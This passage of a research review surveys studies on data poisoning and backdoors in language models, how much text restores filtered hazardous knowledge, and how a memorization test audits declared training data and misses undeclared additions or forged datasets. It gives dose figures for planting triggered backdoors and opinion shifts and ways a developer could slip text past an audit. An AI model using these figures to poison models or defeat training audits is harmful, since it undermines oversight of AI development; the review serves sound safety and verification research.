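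Neither a fixed count nor a fixed share of documents fits these results well. With the rare string, a 1.7-billion-weight model that saw 50,000 documents in 40 billion tokens reached 20.8 percent on the 32-try measure. Three models of the same size that saw ten times as many documents in 100 billion tokens averaged 4.0 percent, and the best reached 9.4 percent. Runs clearly vary a lot by chance. The content of the documents also matters. When Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text but wrote the documents differently, the 4-billion-weight model's result fell from 92.7 percent to 3.2 percent. The amount needed with one set of documents may therefore differ greatly from the amount needed with another.

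The study is clearer on two other points. Post-training did not remove the strongest backdoor, which succeeded 92.0 percent of the time after the first stage and 92.7 percent after the last. Larger models were more vulnerable. Models of all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1 percent of poisoned text, and the ordinary trigger's success rate rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest.

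### Text that shifts opinions

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a behaviour that needs no special trigger in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They added short passages that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model then preferred that company on questions it had not seen. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight.

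The added text made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of training tokens. Larger models had larger corpora, so the same share meant twenty times as much added text for the largest model as for the smallest. Converting the shares into token counts allows comparisons between models trained on similar amounts of added text at shares ten times apart. The shifts are percentage-point differences from a clean model of the same size, measured before post-training.

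| Added text, in tokens | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 270,000 | 65 million weights, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million weights, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| about 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| about 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| about 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

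In most rows the two models shifted by similar amounts, so the amount of text predicts the effect much better than its share of the corpus does. This extends Souly and colleagues' finding to a behaviour without a planted trigger, at least before post-training. But the caveat about their main series also applies here, because the larger model was trained on a larger corpus.

Most of the effect disappeared when Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions and conversations that contained none of the added passages. At a share of 0.1 percent, the smallest model's shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4, about 40 percent of its original size. The largest model's shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, or 14 percent of its original size, and the 709-million-weight model's fell to less than a point.

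Larger models lost more of the planted opinion, but in the agent study they ended up with the stronger backdoor. This may be because instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which is where the opinions appeared, but doesn't change how it reacts to a trigger that is absent from the tuning data. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, including the amount of post-training and the size of the models.

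### When a small fixed count is plausible

The post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* asks whether more sophisticated behaviours need a larger "mass" of poisoned text. The agent results suggest that they do, but sophistication is hard to define, and other properties also seem to matter.

The most important may be a cue that other training text rarely contains. Clean text that never mentions the trigger gives the model no reason to unlearn what follows it, so adding more of it does little to cancel the association. General damage to a model works differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

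Δ ≈ *C* · *ε*^*a*,

where *ε* is the corrupted share of the tokens and *C* and *a* depend on the model and the stage of training. Here good and bad text compete over the same predictions. With the number of bad documents fixed, a larger corpus lowers *ε*, and the formula predicts less damage for the same model and stage of training.

Clean text can even strengthen a triggered behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned two small models on 600 examples in which a user with a particular name asked for a bird and the answer was an obsolete nineteenth-century bird name. Trained on these examples alone, the models rarely sounded like someone from the nineteenth century on other topics. With 20,000 added examples that used other user names and modern bird names, they sounded that way in 72 and 77 percent of their answers to users with the trigger name,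 and rarely for anyone else.

Their explanation is that a model needs the clean examples to tell whether the old-fashioned style belongs to the name or to the task of naming birds. Clarke and colleagues found that the effect needs clean examples that closely resemble the poisoned ones, so pretraining text may not provide a similar contrast, even though nearly all of it lacks the trigger. They also found that the effect needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples instead of 600 and the same total amount of training, one model's rate was 8 percent instead of 77.

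*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for why modern networks need so little poisoned data. It analyses a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. If the neuron can adapt what it responds to, it becomes a detector for the trigger. The signal the trigger must provide then grows only as *π*^(−1/4) as the poisoned share *π* shrinks, compared with *π*^(−1/2) for a model with fixed features. If the dataset grows 20 times larger but the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the adaptable neuron needs a signal about 2.1 times as strong, while a model with fixed features needs one about 4.5 times as strong.

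Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the constant count, but it explains only part of the result. Souly and colleagues' larger models did not need a stronger trigger. For a trigger of fixed strength, the theory implies that the poisoned share must stay constant, so the number of poisoned examples would have to grow with the dataset. The theory also leaves out model size. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the need for more examples.

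The number of documents needed also depends on the response being taught. A language model can already write German, and random tokens require no skill, so the backdoors of Souly and colleagues only had to connect a cue to something the model could already do. The agent's command was a fixed string, but the agent had to produce it in the middle of unrelated tasks, in a format it learned only in post-training, and 500,000 tokens produced only a trace of the behaviour.

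A few hundred documents are therefore plausibly enough to teach a model a simple response to a distinctive cue, if later training does not work against it. To rule out such a behaviour, an auditor would need a detection limit below about half a million tokens, however large the corpus. The same figure can't be assumed to hold for behaviours that must work across many situations, or for changes in how a model answers ordinary questions after post-training.

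## How much text gives a model a hazardous capability

To help with a dangerous task, a model needs many facts, the links between them and the skill to use them, rather than a single fact or a single response to a cue. A doctor suggesting a treatment, for example, has to know many symptoms, illnesses and drugs, know which go with which, and apply all this to a patient who doesn't quite match the textbook. A capability also comes in degrees, so there may be no sharp point at which a model acquires it. Researchers have mostly used indirect methods to study how much text is enough. They remove text on a subject, then measure how much the model still knows or how much text restores the knowledge.

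### An estimate from facts and exposures

A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

tokens needed ≈ *F* × *E* × *t*,

where *F* is the number of facts the model lacks, *E* the number of exposures it needs to learn each one, and *t* the length of an exposure in tokens. The table sets *t* at 20 and takes three values of *E* from the research on single facts. Two are the extrapolated figures for a run of 20 trillion tokens, 150 exposures for a model with 70 billion weights and 2,000 for one with 7 billion. The third is the 300 exposures that taught Gaber and colleagues' small models most of their facts.

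| Missing facts | 150 exposures each | 300 exposures each | 2,000 exposures each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 million tokens | 0.6 million | 4 million |
| 1,000 | 3 million | 6 million | 40 million |
| 10,000 | 30 million | 60 million | 400 million |

Nobody knows how many facts a given hazardous capability requires, so the rows are only illustrations.

The estimate is too low if only some of a document's tokens state facts the model is missing. If a tenth do, the total is ten times as high. The total also rises because documents repeat some facts far more often than others. Suppose the model needs 1,000 facts, and the second most common appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The model then has to read 45 million tokens of facts to see the rarest one 300 times, compared with 6 million if all were equally common. The formula also leaves out the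 links between facts. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, an exposure helped least with sentences that required the model to combine several statements.

The estimate is too high if the model can work out part of the subject from permitted text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia after removing the articles that a classifier had labeled as biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. The model still predicted unseen biology articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about a twentieth of the computation. Also removing the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment made little difference. Some of the remaining ability was skill at predicting English prose, but articles on other subjects presumably taught the model some biology too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight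 AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has approved.

A user may also supply some of the facts the model lacks, or need help with only one part of a task. Together, these errors could make the estimate too high or too low by a factor of ten or more.

### Filtering out biothreat-related text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a safety filter on models large enough to answer questions about the filtered subject, biothreat proxy knowledge. This knowledge consists of harmless facts about dual-use biology that stand in for dangerous ones. The researchers measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed an "annealing"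 stage with more scientific and instructional text.

The filter flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers on the subject. The strong version removed all flagged documents, about 35 million (8.42 percent) from the main stage and 9.36 percent from the annealing stage. The weak version did the same in the main stage, but in the annealing stage a second classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only 4.96 percent of that stage's documents. To keep the amount of training equal, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass through the remaining text.

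Many WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46 percent accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In a second test, they showed the model each question without the options and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

| Model | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
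|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models scored at or barely above chance, and they lost little general knowledge. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on that test, so it also knew little about the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the original question set, and their models were weaker than other open models of similar size.

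A lack of practice with multiple-choice questions does not explain the low scores. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on about 36 million tokens of such questions, excluding biothreat-related ones, the weakly filtered model and the unfiltered model both gained about 2 points. The filtered models could also answer biothreat questions when given a passage containing the answer. Non-experts would have found these questions trivial with the passage, so this tests reading more than expertise. Still, it suggests that the filter removed facts but left the general skill of using them, which a model can learn from text that passes the filter.

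Even a good filter can leave many documents on the subject in the training data. The term list caught 98 percent of the documents on the subject in O'Brien and colleagues' test set. Those were research papers, rewritten versions of them, and web pages that the list had already flagged, so the result doesn't show how much the list misses in ordinary web text. If 1 percent of the main-stage documents were on the subject and the list missed 2 percent of those, about 82,000 documents, or 100 million tokens, would have remained in training. The 1 percent is a guess, but it is close to the 0.94 percent that a much laxer version of the filter removed.

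If the guess is roughly right, 100 million tokens of such text, scattered among 500 billion, were not enough to raise the score above chance with the options hidden. A document with fewer than two technical terms probably teaches less than a research paper, so 100 million tokens of papers might have had more effect. The leftover text also matters to an auditor because it is part of the declared corpus, and anything it teaches reduces how much added data is needed to complete the capability.

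### How much text restores the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 research papers on the subject. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens and 10,000 updates. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred updates. In their plots of test scores against updates, the filtered models resisted relearning for more than ten times as many updates as models with such safeguards. They describe the filtered models as resistant throughout the 10,000 updates and do not say how much text would fully restore the knowledge.

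Two other studies measured how much text a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered model's loss. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until they predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents with the most medical content, a fifth of all tokens, from a corpus of educational web pages. They then fine-tuned the filtered model on medical papers until its loss on unseen papers matched the unfiltered model's.

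| Study | Model | What had to recover | Subject text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights, medical documents removed | loss on medical papers | 0.1 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights, biology removed | loss on biology articles | 85 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights, biology and related subjects removed | loss on biology articles | 92 million |
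| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights, biothreat-related documents removed | accuracy on proxy questions | still resistant after 305 million |

The amounts differ so much partly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned medicine from web pages, while the filtered model was trained on the same kind of papers that the test used. The filtered model could therefore catch up partly by learning how medical papers are written. In the Wikipedia experiment, both models learned from the same kind of article. The filter had removed about 137 million tokens of biology, and undoing its effect took roughly two thirds of that amount.

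A model needs specific facts to answer questions, and 305 million tokens of research papers may repeat each fact only a few times. If five of the papers state a fact, a model trained on them twice sees it ten times. Gaber and colleagues' models needed hundreds of exposures, though those models were much smaller.

The amount needed also depends on how the model was trained. Glarou and Jaggi trained a second model on the same filtered corpus, but at regular intervals they updated it in a way that raised its loss on some of the removed medical documents. This model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to reach the same loss, about 20 times as many as the model that was only filtered. Neither model had learned medicine from the removed documents, so the number of tokens needed partly reflects how hard the weights are to change.

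*Bergson*, a 2026 paper on software for tracing what a model learned from which text, reports fine-tuning O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85 percent of them from the biothreat-related papers. Leaving out a random tenth of the tokens raised the loss on the test questions by only 0.003, so 13 million tokens made little difference at that point. Leaving out the tenth that the software rated most influential raised it by 0.062. Token counts are therefore a crude measure of a dose, because a small part of the text can produce most of the effect.

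### Why relearning differs from pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments may underestimate how much hazardous text a model needs in pretraining to gain a capability. Fine-tuning gives the model the missing text in concentrated form, and the researchers test the model soon afterwards. Text added during pretraining is mixed with far more text on other subjects, and its effect fades as training continues.

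Other differences work in the opposite direction. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned at a fifteenth of the highest learning rate used in pretraining, so the same text may have changed the model less. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model may learn a subject less well when it sees the text in fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that better fine-tuning methods might restore the knowledge sooner.

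The number of updates also differs. In fine-tuning, the 305 million tokens came in 10,000 batches of about 33,000 tokens each. Spreading them evenly over the original run would have added about 2,300 tokens to each of its 131,000 4.2-million-token batches. The model would then have had more than ten times as many updates that included the subject, but the subject would have made up less than a thousandth of each batch. The experiments on facts and backdoors suggest that both the number and the strength of updates matter, but no study has compared the two schedules for a whole subject.

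Matching the unfiltered model also doesn't necessarily make a filtered model dangerous, because a weak unfiltered model may lack the hazardous capability altogether. If the unfiltered model far exceeds what a dangerous task requires, a partial recovery would be enough to make the filtered model dangerous.

### Short passages in ordinary documents

Researchers who count documents on a subject can overlook text about it in documents about something else. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and test the same idea on medicine, again as a harmless stand-in. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, using filters that either removed whole documents or blocked individual medical tokens. The stricter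 of their two token filters replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so the model neither read the token nor learned to predict it.

About 23 percent of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37 percent more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier labelled 18 percent of documents as medical, so at least 59 percent of all documents passed the document filter with some medical tokens in them, and at least 19 percent passed despite being more than a tenth medical. The token classifier makes mistakes, so some documents counted as having a few medical tokens may have had none. The document filter also removed a lot of harmless text, since only half the tokens in the documents it labelled as medical were medical.

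Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering as lost computation. Their largest model trained on document-filtered text predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with about a thirtieth of the computation. With the stricter token filter, the fraction was less than a seven-thousandth. They increased the model and the corpus in proportion, so computation grew with the square of either. A thirtieth of the computation therefore means a model and a corpus each about 5.5 times smaller, and a seven-thousandth means each is about 84 times smaller.

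The gap between the two filters suggests that models learn a good deal of medicine from short passages in permitted documents. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because a model that is never trained to predict medical words will have a high loss on medical text, whatever else it has learned. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss favours token filtering for this reason, so they also tested the largest models with questions. On two multiple-choice medical exams, models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance. When the models wrote their own answers to common health questions, token filtering reduced correctness to a tenth or less of the unfiltered model's level, and document filtering reduced it less.

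A developer who filters whole documents can truthfully say "we excluded all documents about this subject" while millions of shorter passages on it remain in the corpus. An audit that looks only for added data would not find these passages, because they are part of the data the developer declared.

### Leaving a known share of the text in

The most direct way to measure how much text is enough is to leave a known share of the target text in the training data and see what the model learns. Shilov and colleagues did this with Spanish in place of a hazardous subject. They trained a model with 64 million weights on simple children's stories, about 480 million tokens in English and 720 million in Spanish, and varied the share of Spanish that got past the filter, starting from zero. The loss on Spanish fell quickly when even a small share remained.

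The smallest leak that Shilov and colleagues describe in detail is 1 percent, or about 7 million tokens. That is small compared with the Spanish they removed, but it is about 1.5 percent of the text the model trained on. In a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, the same share would be 300 billion tokens. They didn't vary the amount of English separately, so the experiment can't show whether the number of Spanish tokens or their share matters. Spanish is probably easier to learn from a small sample than a scientific subject, because common words and grammar recur in almost every sentence, while a particular scientific fact may appear in one document out of thousands.

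The experiment also shows that the effect of leaked text depends on how a model is trained. Shilov and colleagues steer what the model learns from known target text into a small set of weights, which they delete after training. Unlabelled target text then mostly changes the same weights. A model trained this way on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model learned from 965,000 tokens, about 1/150 as many. Their paper tests the method only on small models. If it works on large ones, a developer could raise the amount of leaked text sufficient to give a model a hazardous capability without improving the filter.

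Rathi and Radford varied the quality of their medical filter by randomly reversing some of its labels. Reversing 5 percent, for example, raises the error rate from about 11 percent to 15. The first small increases in error made filtering much less effective, and further increases made less difference, similar to the steep initial fall in the Spanish experiment. However, reversing labels also made the filter remove harmless text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of medical text getting through the filter.

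A filter can make up for poor accuracy by removing more text. Rathi and Radford set their classifier to remove between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. The stricter settings caught more of the medical text and left the models with less medical knowledge, but also made them worse at other subjects. In another experiment, they turned the filter on only after 40 percent of training, which made it about ten times less effective than filtering from the start, measured in lost computation.

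### Model size and the missing minimum

Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical text became more effective as models grew. They compared each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. Both get better at medicine as they grow, but the unfiltered one improves faster, so the gap widens. A large filtered model can still be better at medicine than a small one, so the finding is compatible with the worry that large models can learn from very little text. If a filter always misses the same share of the target text, a larger corpus also leaves more of that text in the training data.

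Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend may reverse in sufficiently capable models, which might learn a dangerous capability from a few samples that filtering misses. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was far too small to test this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also leaves open whether larger models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering.

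No published study gives a minimum number of documents for a hazardous capability. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to studying this directly, but they compared different filters and did not put known amounts of the removed text back into pretraining. The studies that varied how much excluded text leaked into training used models too small to perform dangerous tasks, so they measured loss on Spanish stories or medical papers. To find the minimum, researchers would have to train a series of capable models with different known amounts of the excluded text and test what each could do. That would be expensive, and every run that produced the capability would create a dangerous model.

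Any estimate of how much text is enough is therefore a judgement. For a capability that depends on about a thousand missing facts, 3 million tokens is a reasonable low figure, based on 150 exposures per fact. A high figure is 300 million tokens, about the amount of fine-tuning text that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood, though the amount needed could be higher still. At 1,000 tokens per document, the range is 3,000 to 300,000 documents. Even the low figure is seven times the text in the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor, but the high figure is only 0.0015 percent of a 20-trillion-token corpus.

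## How the memorization test works and why it misses undeclared data

Estimates so far of how much text is sufficient range from a few thousand tokens for a single fact to perhaps 300 million for a hazardous capability. An audit protects against these harms only if it can detect smaller amounts. The least demanding audit of a transcript is the memorization test of Choi and colleagues, which needs only the checkpoints and a sample of documents. It is good at checking whether the developer used the documents it declared, but it reveals almost nothing about undeclared documents, even when there are a great many.

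### The memorization score

When a model trains on a document, its loss on that document falls slightly more than its loss on similar documents it has not seen. Choi and colleagues turn this difference into a score. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*,

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on validation documents at *W*) − (loss on *d* at *W*).

The validation documents come from the same collection as the training data, but the developer never trains on them. Some documents are easier to predict than others and score high before the model has ever seen them. Choi and colleagues therefore also look at the jump in the score between two consecutive checkpoints:

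Δ(*d*, *i*) = *M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ) − *M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ₋₁).

In an invented example, the average validation loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18 during a segment, while the loss on one document falls from 2.90 to 2.83. The document's score rises from 0.30 to 0.35, a jump of 0.05. The document's loss falls by 0.07, but 0.02 of that is general improvement, which the validation documents share.

Choi and colleagues calculated the scores for all 18 segments of a run in which they trained a small version of GPT-2. On average, a segment's documents scored highest at the checkpoint saved right after that segment, and their scores then declined gradually. This pattern, called the local memorization effect, also appeared in a run that went through the data twice, in a new random order each time. By comparing the results with a different random order, they confirmed that the peak depends on when the model was trained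 on the documents.

Most documents in a segment had a jump above the median, so the auditor does not have to test them all. A sample of 1 percent was enough to show the effect, and sometimes 0.1 percent was. For each segment, the auditor computes losses on a 1 percent sample at two checkpoints, and on equally large samples of validation documents and other training documents at one checkpoint. Computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the test takes about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original run (4 × 1% × 1/3).

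The test works well against invented checkpoints. Choi and colleagues simulated a developer who joins the first half of one training run to the second half of another and reports them as a single run, which would hide the text used in the first half of the second run. At the join, the scores of the earlier declared segments dropped abruptly because the second model had never been trained on those documents. The test can therefore expose undeclared training that replaced declared training.

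### A bound on how much declared data the developer skipped

A developer might also have used only part of a segment's declared documents. To estimate how many it skipped, the auditor finds the value that 10 percent of the validation documents' jumps fall below, then measures what share of the declared documents' jumps fall below it. That share should be about 10 percent if the model was trained on none of the declared documents, and close to zero if it was trained on all of them.

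Write *F* for the share of declared documents below the threshold, *F*₀ for the share in an honest run, and *p* for the share of validation documents below it, here 10 percent. If the developer skipped a fraction *κ* of the segment, and the skipped documents behave like validation documents, then

*F* = (1 − *κ*)*F*₀ + *κp*.

Dividing by *p* gives the ratio

*λ* = *F*/*p* = (1 − *κ*)*F*₀/*p* + *κ* ≥ *κ*.

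The ratio is therefore an upper bound on the skipped fraction. The table shows this bound for a hypothetical case in which 0.4 percent of honestly used documents fall below the threshold.

| Declared data skipped | Declared documents below the threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.88% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 5.20% | 0.52 |
| 95% | 9.52% | 0.95 |

An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.09 can conclude that the developer skipped at most 9 percent of the segment. The true figure could be 5 percent, or zero if memorization was weaker than usual in that run. Choi and colleagues therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to retrain the segment, not as proof of a false transcript.

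They tested the bound on GPT-2 by leaving out 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment, using a 1 percent sample and 20 random seeds. The ratio consistently separated the honest run from the others, even when only 5 percent was missing. The bound was also tight for honest runs of the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not for the 70-million-weight model. In the 1-billion-weight model, the ratio for an honest run was still only about 0.05 when the checkpoints were 5,000 updates (roughly 10 billion tokens) apart.

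An auditor can detect smaller omissions with a larger sample. A 1 percent sample of a GPT-2 segment is about 4,800 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the model's standard input length. With the invented figures, about 19 of these would fall below the threshold in an honest run and 42 if the developer had skipped 5 percent. Chance moves these counts by about 4 and 6, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. If the developer had skipped 1 percent, the expected count would be 24, which an honest run could easily produce. An auditor who already knew the honest rate, accepted one false alarm in 100 and wanted to catch 95 omissions in 100 could detect omissions of about 4.5 percent or more.

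The bound also depends on skipped documents behaving like validation documents. If the model trained on a near copy of a skipped document in the same segment, its loss on the skipped document would also fall, and the ratio would be too low. Web text contains many near copies unless the developer has removed them.

### Evidence from larger models

Choi and colleagues found that the local memorization effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training. The effect had largely faded by the last 18 checkpoints in the smallest Pythia model but was still clear in the model with 1 billion weights. Later studies support both findings in models of up to 12 billion weights, though none repeats the whole test.

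The closest published work is *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* by Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024). They used difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics that takes the change in the model's performance on documents it has trained on and subtracts the change on documents it has not. Between consecutive checkpoints, this difference equals the average jump in the memorization score. They applied the method to eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using only 100 sequences from each stretch of 1,000 updates. Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models. The immediate jump shrank during training, along with the learning rate.

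Lesci and colleagues could no longer detect many of the earlier stretches by the end of the first pass through the data, partly because of sample size. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model predicts its later training text better than its earlier text. In Pythia and OLMo models, the correlation between training order and how well the model predicted the text was usually between 0.001 and 0.1. That is far too small to be useful for a single document, but it was unmistakable over as many as a million sequences of 64 tokens. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass was still detectable after 2.3 trillion more tokens of training.

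A third study, *Hubble* (2025), deliberately included some passages 256 times in its models' training data. The models' memory of these passages peaked after the last copy and then declined, and models that saw the passages late in training remembered them better than models that saw them early. The pattern fits the local memorization effect, but a document in an ordinary run may appear only once, so the model's memory of it should be much weaker.

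*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) helps explain why the signal weakens late in training. They measured the loss of finished models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights on every training batch in its original order. The loss was lowest on fairly recent batches. When the learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of the run, the loss rose again on the last batches, because the updates there were too small to change the model much. An auditor therefore needs larger samples for the final segments than for those in the middle.

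Bergsma and colleagues also found that the dip in the loss shrinks as the number of training tokens per weight rises, and that it is about the same in models of different sizes when this number is equal. All Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per weight. This difference, rather than size itself, may at least partly explain why the effect was clearer in the larger models.

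| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Bound on skipped data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 300 billion | 4,300 | loose |
| Pythia, 410 million | 300 billion | 730 | tight |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 300 billion | 300 | tight |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 8.8 billion | 71 | tight |
| (hypothetical) 7 billion | 20 trillion | 2,900 | unknown |
| (hypothetical) 70 billion | 20 trillion | 290 | unknown |

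The GPT-2 model fits this reading. It is not much larger than the smallest Pythia model but was trained on far fewer tokens per weight, and the bound was tight for it. If the ratio of tokens to weights is what matters, the test should still work on a model with 70 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens, but it might work poorly on one with 7 billion weights trained on the same corpus. The comparison is only suggestive, because Bergsma and colleagues measured what a model retains at the end of training rather than the jump between neighbouring checkpoints.

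### How the data can fix its own order

Even a test that reliably matches documents to checkpoints would be of little use if a developer could find a second dataset that leads to the same checkpoints and declare it instead. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how the model would then appear both to have trained and not to have trained on the same examples. Choi and colleagues try to prevent this substitution by making the dataset determine the order in which the model sees the examples.

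Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, a short code that changes completely if even one character of the document changes. The developer combines these hashes with a number of its own choosing and hashes the result to get a seed for a public random-number generator. The generator sets the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. The last documents in this order become the validation set, so the developer cannot hand-pick them. The auditor can repeat the calculation to check that the starting weights and the order match the declared dataset.

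The auditor must also check that the run followed this order. For each segment, the auditor samples the documents that should have been in it and counts how many have a jump above the median for the whole training set. If the order is false, about half should. Suppose 70 out of 100 do. The probability of at least that many by chance is about 0.00004, so the auditor can be confident that the order is right. The test needs far more documents where memorization is weak. If only 51 percent of a segment's documents have a jump above the median, the auditor needs a sample of roughly 40,000 to be equally confident, though samples from different segments can be pooled.

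Suppose a developer trains on a dataset containing hazardous documents, in the order that dataset produces, then declares the dataset without those documents. The shorter dataset has a different seed and therefore an unrelated order. In a run with 18 segments, only about one declared document in 18 would fall in the segment where the model was actually trained on it, so the developer would fail the test. To pass, the developer would need to find a false dataset whose order matches the one used in training. Choi and colleagues argue that nobody can do this efficiently, but their argument assumes an idealised hash function and is not a full proof.

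Order tests can expose a wrong account of a model's training data. According to its documentation, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights trained on a deduplicated version of the corpus. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that its losses instead followed the order of the version with duplicates, a match that would arise by chance with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. They could tell which version the model had trained on because both versions and their orders are public. An auditor who had only the documented version could have seen that something was wrong, but not what the model had trained on instead.

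A developer has to adopt the order commitment before training starts, so it cannot help with existing models. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces the training data during training. For pretraining in several stages, the developer can compute a new seed for each stage. Other ways of deceiving an auditor may remain, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting data and code designed to defeat partial retraining as an open problem.

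The commitment also can't stop a developer from adding undeclared data, because the seed depends only on the declared documents. A developer can compute the seed from the declared dataset, train on it in the correct order, and also train on other text. Every declared document is still in its proper segment, so the order test passes. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and class it as a data-addition problem, which the commitment is not meant to solve.

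It is more useful against accidents. If the training program computes the seed from the files it is about to read, any hazardous documents that slipped past the filter are part of the declared dataset, where an auditor can search for them. Only text that reaches the model by some other route remains undeclared.

### Why undeclared text leaves the scores unchanged

The memorization score, its jump and the bound on skipped data all depend on the losses on declared and validation documents at the checkpoints the auditor measures. Undeclared text can affect the result only by changing the weights, which usually shifts both sets of losses by similar amounts. The score is the difference between the two, so most of the shift cancels out. The model still memorizes the declared documents, and they still score highest at the right checkpoint.

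Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by adding text to the first, tenth or last segment. They added either 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent more in computer code. With a 1 percent sample and four random seeds, the memorization test showed no difference between any of these runs and a run without added data.

These additions are large. Half a segment is about 245 million tokens, close to the high estimate of 300 million for a hazardous capability. The code came to about 25 million tokens, eight times the low estimate and about 60 times the text in the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor. If the test can detect added data at all, the addition must therefore be larger than 245 million tokens in a run of only 8.8 billion. An even larger addition might make the model forget some of the declared documents before the next checkpoint, but Choi and colleagues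 did not test one.

Testing more declared documents would not help an auditor detect undeclared data. A larger sample lowers the detection limit for skipped data because each declared document's score gives some evidence of whether the developer used that document, but the scores give no such evidence about undeclared data. An auditor could score every document in the transcript at every checkpoint and still miss an undeclared addition of half a segment.

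Liu and Sharma reached the same conclusion in 2026, when they ran the test as a baseline for their own system. They substituted, added and removed varying amounts of text, and found that the test could not reliably detect additions. They explain that a model can memorize all the declared data in the right order and still have trained on something else. They add that a filtering claim requires evidence that a text was excluded, and memorization is only evidence that a text was included. Their system is meant to provide the missing evidence with a signed record of the run.

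Without such a record, an auditor looking for text missing from the transcript has to either guess which documents were left out and test the model on them, or retrain part of the run.

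## What an auditor can detect with a list of suspect documents

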